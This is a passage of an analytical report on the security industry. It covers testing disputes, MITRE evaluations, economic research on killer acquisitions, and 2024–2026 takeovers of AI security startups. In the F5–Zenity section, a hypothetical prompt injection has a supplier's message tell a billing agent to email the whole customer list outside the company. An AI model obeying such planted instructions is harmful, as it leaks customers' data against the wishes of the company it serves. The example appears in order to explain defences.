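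CrowdStrike had supported the general idea in 2024 but warned that Windows still needed significant work before a strong security product could do without a kernel driver. Its own driver loads early during startup to catch malicious programs that start before user mode does. Security vendors will therefore judge the platform by what it lets them see and block. Elastic Security Labs' *Windows Endpoint Security Platform*, from a company that sells a competing product, found that the platform still could not do some things in late 2026.

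As in 2006, Microsoft is setting technical terms for its own competitors. David Weston, the Microsoft vice president in charge of Windows security, acknowledged the competition in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* but said it was in Microsoft's interest to make the other vendors successful. John Snyder, a Microsoft reseller, told CRN in *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services Outside Windows* that he could nonetheless imagine less need for other companies' products if Windows and Microsoft's own tools became strong enough.

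Running code from fewer vendors in the kernel should mean fewer crashes like the one in 2024. But if most security products rely on one Microsoft component, a flaw in that component could weaken them all at once. It is too early to compare the two risks.

### NSS Labs and the right to test

Customers need independent tests to judge whether a suite's tool is as good as a specialist's. In early 2017 NSS Labs, a testing company, gave CrowdStrike's Falcon a "caution" rating. CrowdStrike asked a court to block publication, arguing that the test was faulty and incomplete. The judge refused, and NSS Labs published the report.

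CrowdStrike's complaint had some merit. The companies settled in May 2019, and NSS Labs apologised. It admitted that it had not finished the test or turned on Falcon's preventive features, according to SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing*. The other terms were confidential, so outsiders can't tell how freely NSS Labs made these admissions.

By then NSS Labs had sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body that sets rules for tests. It accused them of conspiring to boycott testers who didn't follow AMTSO's standard. It also said the vendors' licence agreements prevented it from legally buying their products for public tests, as SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET* reported. NSS Labs had got around this by getting CrowdStrike's Falcon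 through a reseller, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'*.

The two sides also disagreed about AMTSO's draft standard, which required testers to tell vendors in advance how they would test a product. NSS Labs compared this to handing out the answers before an exam, while AMTSO thought it would assure customers that tests were fair. The Falcon test supports both views. The vendor's help could have prevented the configuration mistake, but testers who need a vendor's help, as testers of AI guardrails also do, can't easily publish a result the vendor dislikes.

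AMTSO asked the court to treat it as a standards body, which would have protected it from the strictest kind of antitrust claim. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) urged the court not to assume that AMTSO qualified. The law protects standards bodies only if no single interest dominates them, and AMTSO had conceded that "vendors do numerically outnumber testers" among its members. The department took no position on whether there had been a conspiracy.

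In August 2019 the judge dismissed the claims, partly because NSS Labs had not shown how the alleged boycott harmed the market as a whole. NSS Labs filed a new version of the claims in October and dropped them on December 3, according to Symantec's lawyers, Wilson Sonsini (2019). No court ruled on whether the licence terms were lawful.

NSS Labs had already softened its reporting. In its 2019 test it removed the names of products with low scores, an approach its chief executive called "promote, not demote". That may have reduced its legal risk, but customers can learn little about a bad product if the results don't name it.

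NSS Labs closed on October 15, 2020, and blamed the pandemic. But former employees said in SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil* (2020) that it had been short of cash well before then, and some thought the antitrust suit had been an expensive mistake. A private equity firm, Consecutive, had quietly bought the company in October 2019, on terms that left some employees' shares almost worthless. The closure did follow a takeover, but the buyer was not a security vendor, and NSS Labs was probably in trouble already.

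### Withdrawals from MITRE's evaluations

Vendors volunteered for MITRE's tests, so MITRE did not have to sue anyone to run them. Each year since 2019, MITRE has announced one or more real hacking groups, imitated their methods and recorded which steps each product detected. It publishes the results without ranking the products. Vendors know roughly which methods to expect and can adjust their products during the test, so a good result shows what a well-prepared product can do under its vendor's supervision. A customer's busy staff may not get the same protection.

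The number of vendors in the MITRE evaluations fell from 30 in 2022 to 29, then 19, and then 11 in 2025. Microsoft withdrew from the 2025 test in June, six months after using its previous result in its advertising, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. All three said they wanted to use their resources for their own products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025).

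MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, accepted that the test took a lot of work and that his team might have made it too hard. He also said that a yearly forum where MITRE and the vendors discussed the test's aims had lapsed. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, called the evaluations "vendor theater", although CrowdStrike took part that year.

There were good reasons to doubt the results. In 2024 MITRE added harmless activity to see whether products would raise false alarms, and some vendors responded with settings that no real security team could have used, because they turned all kinds of activity into alerts. Forrester's analysts considered that year's high scores unreliable. About two thirds of the products detected less than half of the attack steps in 2024, while in 2025 the average detection rate was close to 100 percent. Techzine attributes the jump partly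 to weaker products leaving the test. Weakness can't explain every departure, since Palo Alto Networks said in its withdrawal statement that it had detected everything in the previous two tests.

Eleven of the 19 vendors on MITRE's 2024 list of participants were missing from the 2025 list. They included small French companies such as HarfangLab and Tehtris as well as Microsoft and Cisco. Eight vendors stayed, and three others joined, including CrowdStrike. Problems with the test put off vendors of every size, so the large ones may not have left just because they no longer needed outside approval.

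The large vendors probably lose less by leaving the tests, though. A little-known company needs a good result to get a customer's attention, whereas Microsoft can offer Defender to companies that already pay for its other products. If the leading suites stay out, a specialist that does well can't compare its result with theirs. This matters most for mid-sized customers deciding whether a specialist tool is worth its price on top of a suite.

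For 2026, MITRE planned to bring back the vendor forum and promised more consultation, consistency and rigour (MITRE, 2025). In May 2026, the Canadian security company Field Effect announced that it would take part in that year's evaluations for the second time in a row (Field Effect, 2026). Field Effect was not among the 11 vendors in the 2025 test of enterprise products, so it may have meant one of MITRE's other evaluations. It is unclear whether Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks returned.

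## What economists measured about startup takeovers, 2018–2026

Economists have followed thousands of takeovers in other industries, mainly drugs and software, to find out how often buyers drop what they bought. A few famous cases such as PGP and Bugtraq are not enough to show this. Much of the research starts from a short calculation that explains why a buyer may abandon a good project its founders would have finished.

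### When a buyer drops a project

Suppose a startup has a half-finished product. Finishing it will cost another $25 million, and the product will then earn $40 million. The startup has nothing else to sell, so it finishes the product and comes out $15 million ahead.

Now suppose a large vendor that already sells a competing product buys the startup. The vendor earns $90 million without the new product and would earn $110 million with it. The gain is only $20 million because many buyers of the new product would otherwise have bought the old one. Finishing the project still costs $25 million, so the vendor drops it. Economists call this the replacement effect.

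The result reverses if the new product is a complement, meaning it makes the vendor's existing product more valuable. For example, the startup's software might find risky agents while the vendor's software blocks them. If having both raises the vendor's profit to $150 million, the vendor will finish the project even if the remaining cost rises to $50 million, a cost at which the startup alone would give up.

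| Owner of the project | Profit without it | Profit with it | Gain | Remaining cost | Finishes it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | $0 | $40 million | $40 million | $25 million | Yes |
| Vendor with a competing product | $90 million | $110 million | $20 million | $25 million | No |
| Vendor with a complementary product | $90 million | $150 million | $60 million | $25 million | Yes |

A vendor may even buy a startup intending to drop its project, to protect the vendor's own product. This is called a killer acquisition. Suppose competition from the startup's finished product would cut the vendor's profit from $90 million to $65 million. The vendor would gain by paying anything up to $25 million to prevent that, and the startup is worth $15 million to its owners. If the vendor buys it for $20 million and drops the project, both sides gain, but customers never get the new product.

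*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) gives the example of Questcor, which had a US monopoly on a type of hormone drug for rare conditions such as infantile spasms. In 2013 Questcor bought the US rights to a competing drug and did not develop it.

The model also includes the chance that a project fails. An owner continues a project if ρΔ − k ≥ L, where ρ is the chance of success, Δ is the profit that success would add, k is the remaining cost and L is what the owner could get for the project's remains. A buyer that is better at developing products has a higher ρ, which can outweigh the replacement effect. In the example above, success would add $40 million for the startup and $20 million for the vendor with a competing product, so the vendor would need twice the startup's chance of success to be equally willing to continue.

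The model predicts a weaker replacement effect when the buyer has many competitors, because the new product then takes customers from them as well. It also predicts a weaker effect when the buyer's old product will soon lose its profits anyway, as when a drug's patent is about to expire.

### Drug projects

Drugs are good for testing the model because outsiders can follow a project through standard stages of development, whoever owns it. Cunningham and colleagues tracked 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies started between 1989 and 2010. They counted a takeover as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same disease in the same way. Companies rarely announce when they give up on a drug, so the researchers looked for signs of activity each year, such as a new clinical trial or patent application.

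After a takeover, drug projects similar to one the buyer already had were 23.4 percent less likely to show activity in a given year than projects whose buyers had nothing similar (13.4 versus 17.5 percent, adjusted). The two groups had developed at similar rates before the takeovers, and the later gap came almost entirely from markets with few competing drugs.

The researchers used these rates to estimate how many takeovers were killer acquisitions. If a killer acquisition always ends development, and other overlapping projects continue at the normal rate of 17.5 percent, then 23.4 percent of overlapping deals must be killer acquisitions to bring the average down to 13.4 percent. Overlapping deals made up 22.7 percent of the total, so about 5.3 percent of all takeovers were killer acquisitions. Comparing overlapping projects with projects that nobody bought raises the estimate to 7.4 percent.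 The researchers consider these figures conservative, but even if the true share were twice as high, most drug takeovers would have had another purpose.

The best evidence of intent comes from the size of the deals. American companies must report takeovers above a certain value to the competition authorities in advance. Only overlapping deals clustered just below that threshold. Just 1.8 percent of projects from deals just below the threshold reached the market, compared with 9.1 percent from those just above it. There was no similar difference around a lower value chosen for comparison.

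The consultancy Economists Incorporated, in *"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, calls the evidence strongly suggestive but not definitive. Buyers may be choosing which projects deserve more money, and only about a fifth of acquired projects show any further development, whether or not they overlap with the buyer's own. Cunningham and colleagues found the same pattern among startups with a single drug, so it can't come only from buyers picking the best of several. Buyers with overlapping projects also did not pay noticeably less, though they probably would have if they had known the projects were failing. They might have discovered a flaw sooner after the purchase because they knew the science, but that would not explain why their deals clustered just below the reporting limit.

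### Products that the largest technology companies bought

Software doesn't go through clinical trials, so economists use cruder measures. In *Mergers in the digital economy*, Gautier and Lamesch (2021) tracked the products of 175 companies that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2017. By September 2019, 60 percent had been discontinued and 27 percent were still running. They could not determine what had happened to the rest. Most of the discontinued products had disappeared within a year.

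Gautier and Lamesch found that a product in the buyer's core business was about 20 percentage points more likely to disappear after a takeover than one outside it. That fits the theory of killer acquisitions, in which a company buys a startup to eliminate a future competitor. But a buyer may also find it easiest to absorb new technology into the business it knows best, and Gautier and Lamesch say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

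The economists counted a product as discontinued if its owner no longer supplied, maintained or upgraded it under its original name. By that definition, a guardrail that a vendor renames and builds into its suite counts as discontinued, even if ten times as many companies now use it. The figure is therefore weak evidence of whether customers lost any protection.

In *Big Tech Acquisitions and Product Discontinuation*, Gautier and Maitry (2024) extended the list to 329 takeovers through 2021 and separately counted the 40 products (12 percent) whose end one of the companies had announced. The only factor clearly linked to such an announcement was that the product belonged to the buyer's main line of business. An announcement is closer to evidence that the buyer killed the product, though a company may also announce the end of a product that simply failed.

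In *Trends in Big Tech's acquisition strategies*, Bottan and Gautier (2025) found that the same five companies had discontinued 46 of the 56 AI products they bought between 2015 and 2021, or 82 percent, compared with about 61 percent across all industries. They suggest this is either because buyers of AI companies mainly want the technology or because young AI companies fail more often whoever owns them.

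None of these counts includes a comparison group of similar startups that nobody bought. If 70 percent of comparable AI products would have disappeared anyway, takeovers would explain only a small part of the 82 percent. The drug study is more convincing mainly because it includes such a comparison.

The five companies have also bought far fewer startups, which Bottan and Gautier defined as companies no more than three years old with at most 50 employees. The number fell from 62 between 2015 and 2017 to five between 2022 and July 2025. The decline may reflect more attention from competition authorities or a preference for established companies.

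### What happens to the staff

A discontinued product matters less if its developers continue their work at the buyer. Verginer, Parisi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity*, studied 15,318 inventors whose companies took part in 1,375 takeovers between 1990 and 2010. They compared inventors at acquired companies with inventors at companies that were acquired later, so that the comparison group would not include companies no buyer would have wanted.

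Verginer and colleagues report that takeovers raised the share of inventors who had left by 13.5 percentage points over the following five years, and the share who had stopped applying for patents by 6.3 points. They also report that inventors' patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, fell 35 percent, with no clear recovery within five years.

Patents are an imperfect way to track people. An inventor who filed no more patents with either company counted as having left, even if she had become a manager at the buyer. But the results suggest that takeovers disrupt research, and output fell more among inventors who stayed than among those who left.

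Overlap between an inventor's expertise and the buyer's made a large difference. Inventors who had worked in at least four of the buyer's technical fields were less likely to leave, and their output rose. Those with little or no overlap produced less, whether they stayed or not. Buyers may therefore be worst at continuing the research they could not already do themselves, even though that research is often why they wanted the startup.

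Cunningham and colleagues found that only 22 percent of inventors at acquired drug companies moved to the buyer. Yearly patenting fell by about 30 percent among those who moved, compared with less than 10 percent among those who went elsewhere. This makes it unlikely that most buyers stopped projects to free the inventors for better work.

Some takeovers, called acquihires, are made mainly to obtain the staff. For example, Facebook bought the file-sharing service Drop.io in 2010, shut it down and gave its chief executive another job. Facebook may not have been trying to remove a competitor, but *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2025) shows that an acquihire can still be wasteful.

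In their model, a company may hire people it can't use well because a competitor could use them better. Suppose two vendors each earn $100 million and a startup in an unrelated market earns $10 million. If a vendor that can use the startup's team well buys the startup, that vendor's profit rises to $130 million and its rival's falls to $70 million. A vendor that can't use the team well would earn only $105 million after buying the startup. That is less than the $110 million the two companies earn separately, but more than the $70 million the vendor would earn if its rival bought the startup.

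Suppose the poorly matched vendor finds the startup first. If it doesn't buy, its rival has an even chance of being a good match and buying the team, so the first vendor earns $85 million on average. If it buys the startup for $10 million, it keeps $95 million. It therefore buys a team that would have been more productive almost anywhere else, which Benkert and colleagues call talent hoarding.

The result depends on vendors discovering the startup one after another. Hoarding becomes less likely when vendors bid at the same time, when the founders can bargain hard, or when many vendors compete. Hoarding is therefore less likely for a well-known AI security startup with several interested buyers than for a ten-person research group that only one vendor has noticed.

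Acquihired staff also tend to leave sooner than regular hires, according to earlier studies that Benkert and colleagues review. Some may prefer working at a startup. Their departures limit how long a vendor can hoard talent and return some of the knowledge to the market. Verginer and colleagues cite research showing that takeovers make inventors more likely to found new companies.

### Whether takeovers encourage new startups

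A ban on takeovers would save some products from being shut down, but it would also stop some startups from being founded, because a sale is the most realistic way for many founders and investors to get their money back.

*Entry and Acquisitions in Software Markets* (Eisfeld, 2025) estimated the size of this effect for business software. Eisfeld used product descriptions to sort venture-backed startups into markets, then modeled how founders decide whether to enter each one. A takeover can attract founders by showing that they might sell their own company, but it also changes which competitors they will face.

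In her simulations, banning all takeovers of startups cut the number of new entrants by about 16 percent in the average market. Blocking only high-priced purchases by established companies slightly increased the number of entrants. Nobody has tried such a ban, so the accuracy of these figures depends on how well the model describes founders' decisions. HEC Lausanne's *Is it time to rethink Big Tech's acquisition model?* reported an early estimate that a full ban would cut entry by as much as 20 percent.

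The prospect of a takeover can also discourage founders by making customers wait. *Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2022) studies markets where switching products is difficult and people prefer the service others use. If people expect the dominant company to buy a new service and add its features, they have less reason to switch now. The new service then attracts fewer users and is worth less, even to a buyer. Investors call the area around a dominant company a "kill zone" when this effect makes startups there not worth funding.

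For example, a startup's security tool might cost $30,000 to install and be worth $20,000 a year for five years, so a company would normally install it. But if the company expects its security suite to include the same feature after a takeover next year, installing the tool now gains it only one year's benefit. It saves $10,000 by waiting, and the startup loses a customer it might have needed to survive until the sale.

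Kamepalli and colleagues found that changes in venture investment after large purchases by Facebook and Google were consistent with their theory. But Facebook and Google run services that become more useful as more people join. A company can benefit from a guardrail even if none of its competitors use one, so the business software Eisfeld studied is probably a closer comparison for AI security. The funding figures Jonathan Care cited also suggest that investors were still willing to fund young security companies.

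Theorists disagree about how strictly governments should treat takeovers. In *Killer Acquisitions and Beyond*, Letina, Schmutzler and Seibel (2024) model how startups and established companies choose projects. They find that a complete ban on takeovers never increases innovation overall and may reduce it. *Acquisition-Induced Kill Zones* considers a market with several startups, where buying one can discourage the others from entering. Once the threat of their entry is gone, the buyer has less reason to develop what it bought. Even so, the best policy in that model may be to block only some takeovers, as Eisfeld's simulations also suggest.

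### Choosing a project with a buyer in mind

More startups don't necessarily work on a wider range of problems. Suppose a founder could build either a guardrail or a tool that detects harm from many interacting agents. Without a takeover, the guardrail would earn $10 million and the detection tool $12 million, so she would build the detection tool. But if she has an even chance of selling the guardrail company for $30 million, its expected value rises to $20 million. If no vendor wants the detection tool, she will build the guardrail. At the same odds, any sale price above $14 million would lead her to make that choice.

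A count of discontinued products would not include the detection tool, because it was never built. The prospect of a takeover could therefore affect which problems get attention more than anything buyers do afterward. It could also have very little effect. If the detection tool would have earned only $8 million, the founder would have chosen the guardrail anyway, and the problem would have been neglected for lack of customers.

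In *How Do Start-up Acquisitions Affect the Direction of Innovation?*, Moraga-González, Dijk and Motchenkova model a startup that divides its money between a project that threatens an established company and one that doesn't. If the startup expects that company to buy it, it shifts money toward whichever project will raise its sale price. This shift can move its work closer to or further from what society needs.

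A founder who wants a high price may build a product much like the buyer's, since a vendor will pay to remove a competitor. Cunningham and colleagues warn that killer acquisitions could encourage companies to develop drugs that closely copy existing ones. Startups could copy existing guardrails in the same way, which might partly explain why so many guardrails are on sale, though strong customer demand would explain it equally well.

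The fear of being copied can discourage startups from competing with a dominant platform. In *The "Kill Zone"*, Motta and Shelegia (2024) describe a startup whose product complements such a platform and that is considering building a rival one. The platform's owner can copy the startup's existing product, which makes the rival platform less profitable for the startup to build. If the startup expects this, it may build another complementary product instead. This can happen without any takeover, so banning takeovers would not prevent it.

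Buyers may also favour small improvements. Gautier and Lamesch summarise a model by Luis Cabral in which the prospect of a sale encourages startups to improve a dominant company's technology and discourages them from trying to replace it. An improvement is worth most to the company that already has the customers, and a startup can share in that value by selling to it. For AI security, this would mean more tools that make today's agents safer to use and fewer attempts to design agents that don't need those tools.

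These models explain how takeovers could influence founders, but they don't measure how many founders of AI security startups changed their plans. Evidence on founders' choices is scarcer. Rajagopalan, Yue and Wu examined which product categories more than 279,000 developers entered in Apple's App Store, and report that the efficiencies a buyer gains from a takeover can keep later developers out. This finding is about entry into a category and doesn't show which problems the developers would otherwise have worked on.

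### What carries over to AI security

There seems to be no comparable study of security startups. Only 16 of the 347 companies in Bottan and Gautier's data have "security" among their keywords, and the data exclude buyers such as Cisco and F5. Whether the research applies to AI security therefore depends on how closely AI security products and deals resemble those economists have studied.

Killer acquisitions are probably rarer in AI security than in the drug industry, because the startups' products often complement what the buyer sells. F5, for example, wants Zenity's information about agents to improve its own traffic controls. The same reasoning fits Symantec's decision to drop Sygate's home firewall, which competed with Norton, but keep its device-checking software.

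A buyer can apply the same calculation to a single feature. Suppose a connection to a competitor's suite costs $1 million a year to maintain and brings in $3 million. A startup would keep it. A large vendor might find that the connection also lets customers worth $2.5 million a year in profit leave its own suite. That would leave a gain of only $500,000, less than the maintenance cost, so the vendor would do better to drop the connection. A study that recorded only whether the product survived would miss this loss of interoperability. Microsoft's decision to end Sybari's Unix and Linux versions may be an example of such a loss.

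A large company can also buy a startup instead of developing a competing product itself, which Caffarra, Crawford and Valletti (2020) call a "reverse" killer acquisition. Customers then get one product where they might have had two. This could matter more in AI security than the original kind, since Forrester found that vendors were buying the capability instead of building it. But not every vendor would have succeeded on its own, and buying a startup can protect a vendor's customers years earlier.

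The size of a deal affects both the incentive to found startups and the evidence available to economists. Benkert and colleagues cite a report by the American competition authority on purchases by the five largest technology companies from 2010 to 2019 that fell outside the reporting rules. About 65 percent cost less than $25 million, and more than half of the targets had fewer than ten employees. If many AI security deals are this small, authorities will seldom examine them, and economists will have trouble finding even the price. Eisfeld's results suggest, however, that small deals are less likely to discourage new startups than expensive purchases by established companies are.

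The biggest difference between AI security and drugs is that attackers keep changing their methods. This weakens one motive for a killer acquisition, because a vendor has little reason to protect a product that will soon be out of date. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar effect in drugs. Buyers were less likely to stop a competing project if their own patent had less than five years left, although the sample was small.

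Attacks keep changing, so the owner of a security product has to decide every year whether to keep paying for research. Suppose it costs $25 million a year to keep a guardrail effective, and an independent startup would lose $40 million in renewals if it stopped. The startup would keep paying. A vendor that has added the guardrail to its suite might lose only $15 million, because few customers would leave a whole suite over one outdated feature. It could sensibly finish the startup's product, sell it for two years and then let it fall behind. Independent tests could give the vendor more reason to continue by showing customers when the guardrail fails.

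Staff departures could do more damage for the same reason. A drug works just as well after its inventors leave, but a guardrail depends on people who understand the latest attacks. If those people join a new startup, customers may still benefit from their knowledge, but perhaps only by buying another product.

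## The purchase of AI security startups, 2024–2026

In August 2024, Cisco announced that it would buy Robust Intelligence, a startup that tested AI models for weaknesses. Other vendors soon followed. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* counted eight such takeovers in 18 months, worth more than $2 billion in total. The takeovers continued through 2026, with F5 announcing its purchase of Zenity on December 3 of that year.

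Few of the prices are certain. F5 published what it would pay for CalypsoAI, according to Help Net Security's *F5 moves to secure generative AI with CalypsoAI acquisition*. The other 2024 and 2025 prices in the table are Forrester's, and some are approximate. According to Deutscher's *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported a combined price of $495 million for Fiddler and Dreadnode, of which Fiddler probably accounts for about four fifths.

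| Announced | Startup | Buyer | Price | Original product | Place in the buyer's suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Robust Intelligence | Cisco | About $500 million (estimate) | Model testing and guardrails | Model checks in Cisco's cloud security products |
| April 2025 | Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | $650 million | Model scanning and red teaming | Prisma AIRS, its AI security product |
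| May 2025 | Apex Security | Tenable | About $105 million | Control of employees' AI use | AI risks added to its risk management software |
| June 2025 | Invariant Labs | Snyk | Not published | Guardrails and scanning for agents | Security tools for software developers |
| August 2025 | Prompt Security | SentinelOne | About $250 million | Monitoring of AI use | Part of its attack detection software |
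| September 2025 | Aim Security | Cato Networks | $300–350 million (estimate) | Control of AI use | Part of its network security service |
| September 2025 | CalypsoAI | F5 | $180 million | Guardrails and red teaming | Protection for applications that use AI |
| September 2025 | Lakera | Check Point | About $300 million | Guardrails | Protection for models and agents in use |
| September 2025 | Pangea | CrowdStrike | $260 million | Guardrails for developers | AI detection in Falcon |
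| November 2025 | SPLX | Zscaler | Not published | Automated red teaming | AI testing in its network security service |
| November 2026 | Fiddler | CrowdStrike | About $400 million (estimate) | Testing and monitoring of agents | Monitoring in Falcon |
| November 2026 | Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | About $100 million (estimate) | Simulated attacks on agents | Falcon Guardian, which finds and checks agents |
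| December 2026 | Zenity | F5 | About $700 million | Discovery and control of agents | Combined with F5's traffic controls |

The known prices add up to roughly $3.8 billion. That is a lot for young companies, but CrowdStrike has agreed to pay more than eleven times as much for Zscaler. OpenAI, which mainly sells AI models, also bought an AI security startup, Promptfoo, in March 2026.

### Why vendors bought and founders sold

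According to Forrester, large vendors bought AI security startups to get a working product, experts with PhDs and a few large customers without spending years assembling them. Most of all, they wanted to avoid being the only large vendor with nothing to say about AI security.

Buying a startup can be worth the extra cost because the vendor can start selling sooner. Suppose a large vendor could build a guardrail for $60 million and start selling it in two years, or buy a startup for $250 million and start in six months. Buying costs $190 million more but adds a year and a half of sales. If the guardrail would add $150 million a year to the vendor's profit, that head start is worth $225 million, so the vendor should buy. For a smaller vendor that could earn only $50 million a year from the same guardrail, the head start is worth $75 million, so it should build its own. A startup's value to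 a buyer therefore depends largely on how many customers the buyer already has.

Buying a startup mainly to keep up with competitors is less reassuring for customers. A vendor with this motive can settle for an adequate product and may lose interest once every competing suite has one. Buyers announced four of the deals in the table in September 2025, which looks like a rush, though vendors often save announcements for their autumn conferences.

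Forrester gives less attention to the founders. It points to an unstable economy, tight security budgets and governments that want suppliers to keep data and staff in the country, which a startup with 50 employees can't do everywhere. The threat of bundling, which grew with each takeover, probably mattered too.

Founders also have more reason to avoid risk than their investors. Zenity's two founders each own about 10 percent of the company, according to Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026). At F5's price, each stake is worth about $70 million. Suppose each founder had believed that staying independent gave them a one-in-four chance of shares worth $400 million and otherwise nothing. Waiting would have been worth $100 million on average, but most people would still take the $70 million. A fund with shares in thirty startups can take that risk, because one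 great success makes up for many failures.

Zenity raised $125 million at a $500 million valuation in August 2026, less than four months before its sale to F5. It could have kept going for some time, so the most common innocent explanation for a takeover, that the startup would have failed without one, looks weak here. F5 is responsible for whatever it now changes at Zenity.

### F5 and Zenity

Zenity's software maps a company's agents and looks for weak points, such as an agent that can change a database it only needs to read. An administrator can describe forbidden behaviour in ordinary language, and an AI assistant turns the description into a rule. The software checks every action against these rules and blocks any that break them, or shuts down the agent if the breach is serious enough. It also logs the steps that led to the breach and the user session that started the agent, according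 to *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026).

F5 already had guardrails from CalypsoAI and equipment that can block network traffic, but it couldn't use either to determine what an agent was supposed to be doing. "A perfectly valid request can still be the wrong action," Kunal Anand wrote in a blog post that Otto quotes.

For example, a company might give an agent access to its billing database and email so that it can answer customers' questions about their invoices. A supplier's message could contain a hidden instruction to email the whole customer list to an outside address. If the agent followed it, F5's equipment might let the request through, because it would be properly formed and come from an authorised agent. Zenity's software could detect that the request was unusual, because this agent normally answers one customer at a time, but if the email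 platform gave it no way to stop a message, it could only raise an alarm. Together, the two products could recognise the attack and block the message.

F5's traffic data could also help Zenity see what an agent does after it leaves the platform where it started, but an agent that works entirely inside another company's cloud service may never send anything through F5's equipment. Automatic blocking also makes mistakes more harmful. A false alarm from Zenity's software alone may waste ten minutes of someone's time, but if F5's equipment blocks traffic because of the same error, it might stop a legitimate payment.

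F5 puts the price of Zenity at about $700 million, while Globes reports $750 million in cash and $150 million in shares. F5 separately counts shares meant to keep Zenity's employees, according to EconoTimes' *F5 Plans to Acquire Zenity for Approximately $700 Million* (2026), which may explain some of the gap. F5's figure also excludes any cash Zenity holds, which a buyer normally pays for on top, and Zenity had just raised a large amount.

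The extra shares show that F5 knows the staff might leave. Zenity has 260 employees, so even the lower price comes to about $2.7 million per employee. CrowdStrike similarly paid for Seraphic Security, a browser security company, partly in shares that vest over time. Such payments can delay departures, but researchers who stay only until their shares vest may not start projects that take longer.

F5 has told investors that combining the products will reduce its profits. It lowered its forecast of adjusted earnings per share for the year by 4.1 percent and does not expect its profit margins to grow again until fiscal 2029. It is borrowing up to $500 million for the purchase. Deutscher reports that F5 expects Zenity to contribute only $20 million in revenue this fiscal year, which ends in September 2027. If the deal closes around the end of March, the $20 million would cover about half a year,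 and F5 would be paying roughly 17 times Zenity's yearly sales.

These figures make a killer acquisition very unlikely. A company that wanted to shelve a competing product would not tell investors to expect years of spending on it. But F5 has to earn back $700 million, and the quickest way is to sell Zenity's software to its existing customers. Work on agents that don't interact with F5's equipment could easily get lower priority.

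CalypsoAI and Zenity may also overlap inside F5, since both sell rules that block harmful AI behaviour. In its announcement, as carried by Targeted News Service, F5 promises "one set of controls" for users, models and agents. A single set would be simpler for customers, and probably means at least one startup's way of writing rules will disappear. The takeover still needs regulatory approval, and F5 expects to complete it in the first three months of 2027.

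### CrowdStrike and Zscaler

Some of the buyers are now buying each other. On November 23, 2026, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in shares, which would be the largest takeover yet of a company that sells only security products (Alspach, 2026: *5 Things To Know On CrowdStrike’s ‘Watershed’ Zscaler Acquisition Deal*). CrowdStrike mainly monitors activity on computers and in cloud applications. Zscaler controls what people and programs can connect to, and checks whether each one is authorised instead of trusting everything inside the company network.

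Both chief executives said AI agents were the reason to merge now. George Kurtz of CrowdStrike gave the example of an agent that takes confidential data from a laptop and sends it to an unapproved AI model. CrowdStrike would detect the activity on the laptop, and Zscaler would detect where the data was going. After the merger, he said, one switch could stop the agent on the laptop and cut off its connection.

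However, the companies have been connecting their products for years, so customers already had much of the technical benefit without a takeover. CrowdStrike described in an earlier press release how Red Canary, a monitoring service in the Zscaler group, would combine CrowdStrike's data about devices with Zscaler's data about users. Resellers also praised the way the products worked together, one of them because it let customers choose the best tool from each vendor.

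Kurtz answered, correctly, that a partnership connects separate products, while a single company can also combine their data, development plans and sales. CrowdStrike plans to train its security models on Zscaler's network data, and few companies would share that much data with a partner. Merging could also stop the two companies from building the same feature twice. Nobody can judge how much extra protection this would give until the products exist.

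The commercial benefit is easier to see, because CrowdStrike would sell both companies' products under one contract and gain access to about 8,000 Zscaler customers that don't yet buy from it. CrowdStrike has also been expanding among smaller companies, many of which pay an outside firm to run their security, and Kurtz wants to sell Zscaler's products through those firms. If he succeeds, some companies that couldn't manage them on their own will get better protection.

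The merger could make Zscaler harder to use with products from CrowdStrike's competitors. Zscaler has had good reason to work equally well with CrowdStrike and its competitors, but after the merger it would belong to CrowdStrike. Daniel Bernard, CrowdStrike's chief business officer, told Otto that other companies could still build tools for the platform and that CrowdStrike did not want to be a customer's only vendor. His assurance is much weaker than Intel's commitments on McAfee, which included deadlines and arbitration. Even if outside tools stay connected, new features can arrive late or work only with CrowdStrike's own sensor.

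### Four startups under one owner

If the merger goes through, CrowdStrike will own Pangea, Fiddler, Dreadnode and SPLX. The four startups overlap considerably. Fiddler and Pangea both sell software that filters a model's inputs and outputs. Dreadnode and SPLX both attack AI systems automatically to find weaknesses.

The products differ. Fiddler lets developers try different models and settings before they release an agent, and helps them find the step where its reasoning went wrong. Its filters add less than 80 milliseconds to a request. Dreadnode has more than 100 attack methods and also tests the servers that give agents access to tools. It ranks its findings by severity, and Falcon Guardian will use them to recommend improvements, as Deutscher reports.

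Even so, CrowdStrike has little reason to keep paying for two guardrails and two red-teaming products. It will probably keep the better parts of each and drop the rest. The incentive to cut overlapping projects applies here even though CrowdStrike had no competing product before it began buying. Customers may get one very good red-teaming tool, but they would lose some variety, because two teams that attack the same model in different ways can find different flaws.

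Mergers among other vendors may produce more combinations like this. In November 2026, Palo Alto Networks, which owns Protect AI, announced that it would buy the AI company Applied Compute for $4.5 billion. Proofpoint is buying the data security company Varonis for $6.3 billion. Two buyers that a founder chose between in 2025 may now belong to the same company.

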